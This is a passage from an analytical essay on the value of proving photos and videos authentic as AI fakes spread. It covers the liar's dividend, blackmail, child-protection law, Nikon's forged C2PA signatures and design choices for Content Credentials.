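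*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then saw different hypothetical responses from the politician. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation won more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. This worked with people of different parties when the scandal was reported in text, but largely failed when it was shown on video.

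So the dividend was real, but at the time it did not extend to video, the evidence people found most convincing. That may have changed. According to Fstoppers, the first political deepfake to recreate a candidate realistically for more than a minute appeared in an American Senate race in March 2026, two years after the paper was published. If voters now doubt video as readily as text, a politician caught on camera has more to gain from denying it, and a rival has more reason to pay for a signed copy of the footage.

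### Leaks, blackmail and intimate images

As fakes spread, q falls, which should lower the value of unproven compromising material and raise the value of proof. If q drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the value of an unproven file drops from $30 to $10 and the value of proof rises from $70 to $90. This is an inference, since blackmailers and their victims seldom disclose their terms and there is no price series to test it.

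The formula also assumes that a picture does no damage when nobody believes it. Let H be the victim's loss if people believe the picture is genuine, and D the loss if they think it is fake. The most a victim would pay to suppress an unproven picture is then qH + (1 − q)D, and

value of proof = (1 − q)(H − D)

With H at $100, the results are:

| Loss if people think the picture is fake (D) | Victim's limit when q = 0.3 | Victim's limit when q = 0.1 | Value of proof when q = 0.1 |
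|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | $10 | $90 |
| $60 | $72 | $64 | $36 |
| $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Political leaks are probably close to the top row. A memo that voters think is forged does little harm to its supposed author and may even win the politician some sympathy, as in Schiff and colleagues' experiments. Deniability therefore protects politicians well, so a signature that removes it is very valuable to whoever holds the leak.

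Authenticity matters less for intimate images, because they can humiliate a victim even when viewers think they are fake. In these cases, the spread of fakes hardly lowers the value of genuine images, and proof that an image is genuine adds little to its value.

Blackmailers may not need genuine material. The FBI warned in June 2023 that people were reporting blackmail with fake sexual images made from ordinary social media photographs. In the middle row, each threat is worth slightly less after fakes spread, $64 instead of $72. But if forgery lets blackmailers threaten ten times as many people, far more people are harmed.

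Content Credentials would help some victims and hurt others. Once most genuine photographs are signed, viewers have a reason to doubt an unsigned fake. But a thief who copies original photographs from a Pixel 10 also gets their signatures. The signature would not name the owner, but viewers could recognise the victim's face, and the signature would undermine the victim's claim that AI had made the picture.

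The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove both real intimate images and realistic computer-made ones within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim can therefore request removal without saying whether the picture is real.

### The substitution argument in child protection law

A cheap fake can displace the real thing if buyers accept it, which was the hope behind synthetic rhino horn. The US Supreme Court considered this argument about child sexual abuse imagery in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), a case about a federal ban on images that appeared to show children but might have involved none. The government argued that such images were part of the same market as real ones and so encouraged abuse. The Court, which struck down the ban, replied that if the two were indistinguishable, computer-made images would drive out the real ones, because few people would risk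 prosecution for abusing a child when they could avoid it.

The Court was reasoning about incentives and had no evidence that any displacement had occurred. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, in which it found no substantial evidence that any of the images then in circulation had been made without abusing real children. Congress also found that defendants increasingly demanded proof that the images in their cases were not computer-generated, an early example of the liar's dividend.

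AI has since removed the technical obstacle, but official accounts describe additional harm rather than displacement. When the British government announced new offences in February 2025, it said offenders were using fake images to blackmail children into further abuse. Images based on photographs of real children also harm those children directly, and investigators can lose time searching for victims who do not exist. Some displacement is still possible, but the argument for tolerating a substitute fails here because it depends on the substitute being harmless.

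Many companies detect this imagery by comparing files with a list of digital fingerprints of known illegal images. New images are not on the list, so matching could in principle shift demand towards them, and therefore towards new abuse. This concern is an inference from how the lists work. But matching limits the repeated circulation of known images, which already harms the people in them, and it can lead police to offenders who are abusing children now. Investigators can add new images to the list as they find them, so any shift in demand is a reason to update lists faster and look for unknown images too, rather than to stop matching.

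### Nikon's forged signatures

Anyone who can make a trusted camera sign a fake can sell or spread that fake as genuine. Researchers at the security company ElcomSoft extracted the signing key from a Nikon camera and published forged pictures that passed Nikon's own check (*Nikon Image Authentication System*, 2011).

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, and by 4 September it had confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. In multiple-exposure mode, the camera would sign a picture that a different camera had taken, so nobody needed to extract a key to get a false signature. Horshack later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems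 Alone* (2025). Early customers therefore also lost the proof attached to their genuine photographs.

Revoking the certificates did not stop forgeries from passing verification. Cameras kept offline could still sign pictures, and the common checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November 2025. When they checked one of Horshack's pictures months later, an Adobe tool still reported its signature as valid and another tool reported it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation. Stout reports that Nikon had still not restored the service by December 2026.

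C2PA made revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. The only method it permits is to ask about one certificate at a time, which can reveal who is examining which picture. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that the checking tool instead download a complete list of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, so that nobody learns which certificate is being checked. If their argument is right, the standard could have had both better privacy and better security.

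A compromised camera could be worth much more than a signature on one picture because, like a code-signing certificate, it can sign any number of fakes. It can still be used to make money after revocation if checking tools don't check for it. So far only the opportunity is documented. Horshack made his forgeries to expose the flaw, and no one is reported to have sold a Z6 III for this purpose.

### Paying for proof of human work

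The same scarcity can benefit honest sellers. As AI pictures become plentiful, some customers will pay extra for work they know a person made. C2PA expects credentialed content to sell for higher prices in the same way. Its assessment rates the likelihood of this as high, but the severity of the harm as low.

Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, found that people valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made, even when they could not tell it from human work. People also valued art labelled as human-made more highly when they compared it with art labelled as AI-made. Part of the premium for human art could therefore come from the label on the competing work, and a law requiring AI labels might raise the price of human art even if human artists changed nothing. These were judgements in experiments, however, and collectors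 spending real money may behave differently.

There is already a market for proof that a camera took an image. Sony promotes its *Camera Authenticity Solution* by telling photographers that being able to show this "carries greater value". The signing licence costs $24.99 a year, and a plan with 30 credits a month for shareable verification reports costs another $7.99 a month. A photographer who used every credit would pay about 34 cents a report, assuming one credit per report. That is Sony's price for the proof, not what a client will pay for a photograph that has it, but photographers have little reason to subscribe unless they expect the proof to win them work or higher fees.

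Sony's cameras also use depth information to check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a picture on a screen. Novels have no equivalent check. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books, but it relies on the author's word. Dishonest authors can therefore claim the premium too. As with other false marks, honest authors lose when buyers trust the mark less.

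Artists can prove more by recording how they work, but C2PA's assessment notes that employers might require such records and so force artists to disclose their techniques. C2PA (2024) lists as a safeguard that the standard does not require anyone to record creative steps. But once an artist has included them, removing them makes the record invalid unless the artist creates a new one.

### Design choices that would help thieves less

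Designers can reduce the value of stolen pictures by limiting how many carry proof of authenticity. C2PA's standard is optional, so people can turn signing off when they photograph something private. But they may lose that choice. The World Privacy Forum warns that products built on the standard could override the standard's privacy guidance, and that distributors or platforms could refuse unsigned work.

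Optional signing is a problem for journalists because people rarely know in advance which picture will matter. Someone who switches signing off for privacy may then film a crime, and the other side in court could ask why the footage has no signature. C2PA acknowledges that the mere existence of credentials might lead judges and jurors to expect more forensic proof, even from witnesses who had no access to the tools.

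Omitting the photographer's identity damages the evidence less. Since version 2.0 of the standard, signatures have identified the device or program, and the standard's fields may not contain explicit personal information. But a separate extension can add an identity. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells a fictional case from a July 2026 report by WITNESS, a human rights organisation. A documentary maker's software attaches her account details to every file by default. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip to a press freedom group, intending to stay anonymous and not realising that the file contains her name.

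Removing the name would not always protect her. In another of WITNESS's scenarios, investigators documenting war crimes leave out all personal details, but the record still identifies the program they used. Their organisation uses the same program for work it publishes under its own name, and few others in the region use it, so a hostile government can work out who made the footage. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* contains seven such scenarios and argues that technical standards need legal and institutional safeguards.

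With anonymous signatures, journalists lose a quick way to confirm a source. An editor can learn which model of camera took a picture but still has to find out who held it, and a court may need that person to testify. Small news organisations that want to sign in their own name also face a barrier, because the device or program that signs must be on C2PA's list of trusted signers.

Camera makers could also make proof expire, as KeyForge does for email signatures, by publishing their old signing keys after a set time. This would seriously weaken news photographs and legal evidence, which may need to be verified years later. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months and broadcasters to keep political advertisements for two years, and a criminal trial can come later still. If keys were published after five years, a thief could no longer use the signatures to prove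 that someone's old holiday photographs were genuine, but could still do so with recent ones.

Some Content Credentials already stop working by accident. In an example from Golaszewski and colleagues, an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. This kind of expiry has the drawbacks of expiry in KeyForge without the main benefit. An ordinary reader sees a failed check, but the private key is still secret, so an expert could use the signature as evidence against the person in the picture.

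*Selective disclosure* lets people prove one fact about a picture while hiding others. Sony's customers can share a report on how a picture was taken and edited without handing over the original, though the report must include some items. A news photographer could show that a picture came from a camera while keeping the exact location secret.

The technical details are easy to get wrong. C2PA lets a camera leave certain parts of a file unprotected by the signature so that someone can remove them later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a C2PA-approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They propose using additional signatures for removals instead. Someone may also recover a deleted location if a service keeps earlier versions of the record and can match them to the picture by its appearance.

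Courts have more reason than newspapers to object to selective disclosure, because a party could prove the facts that help its case and withhold the rest. A judge would need the power to order disclosure of the full record, so withholding the record gives less protection to anyone who fears such an order.

A photographer can also keep control of the proof by separating it from the picture. Rose describes registering a picture by publishing its hash, the short fingerprint explained in the section on stolen emails. Anyone with an identical copy can compute the hash and confirm the match, so a thief who steals the file also gets the proof. If the photographer adds a long random number to the file before computing the hash and stores that number elsewhere, a thief who has only the picture cannot show that it matches. The photographer can still prove the match to an editor or a court by giving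 them the number. The match proves that the file existed by a certain date, not that the scene was real, and the photographer can no longer prove it if the number is lost.
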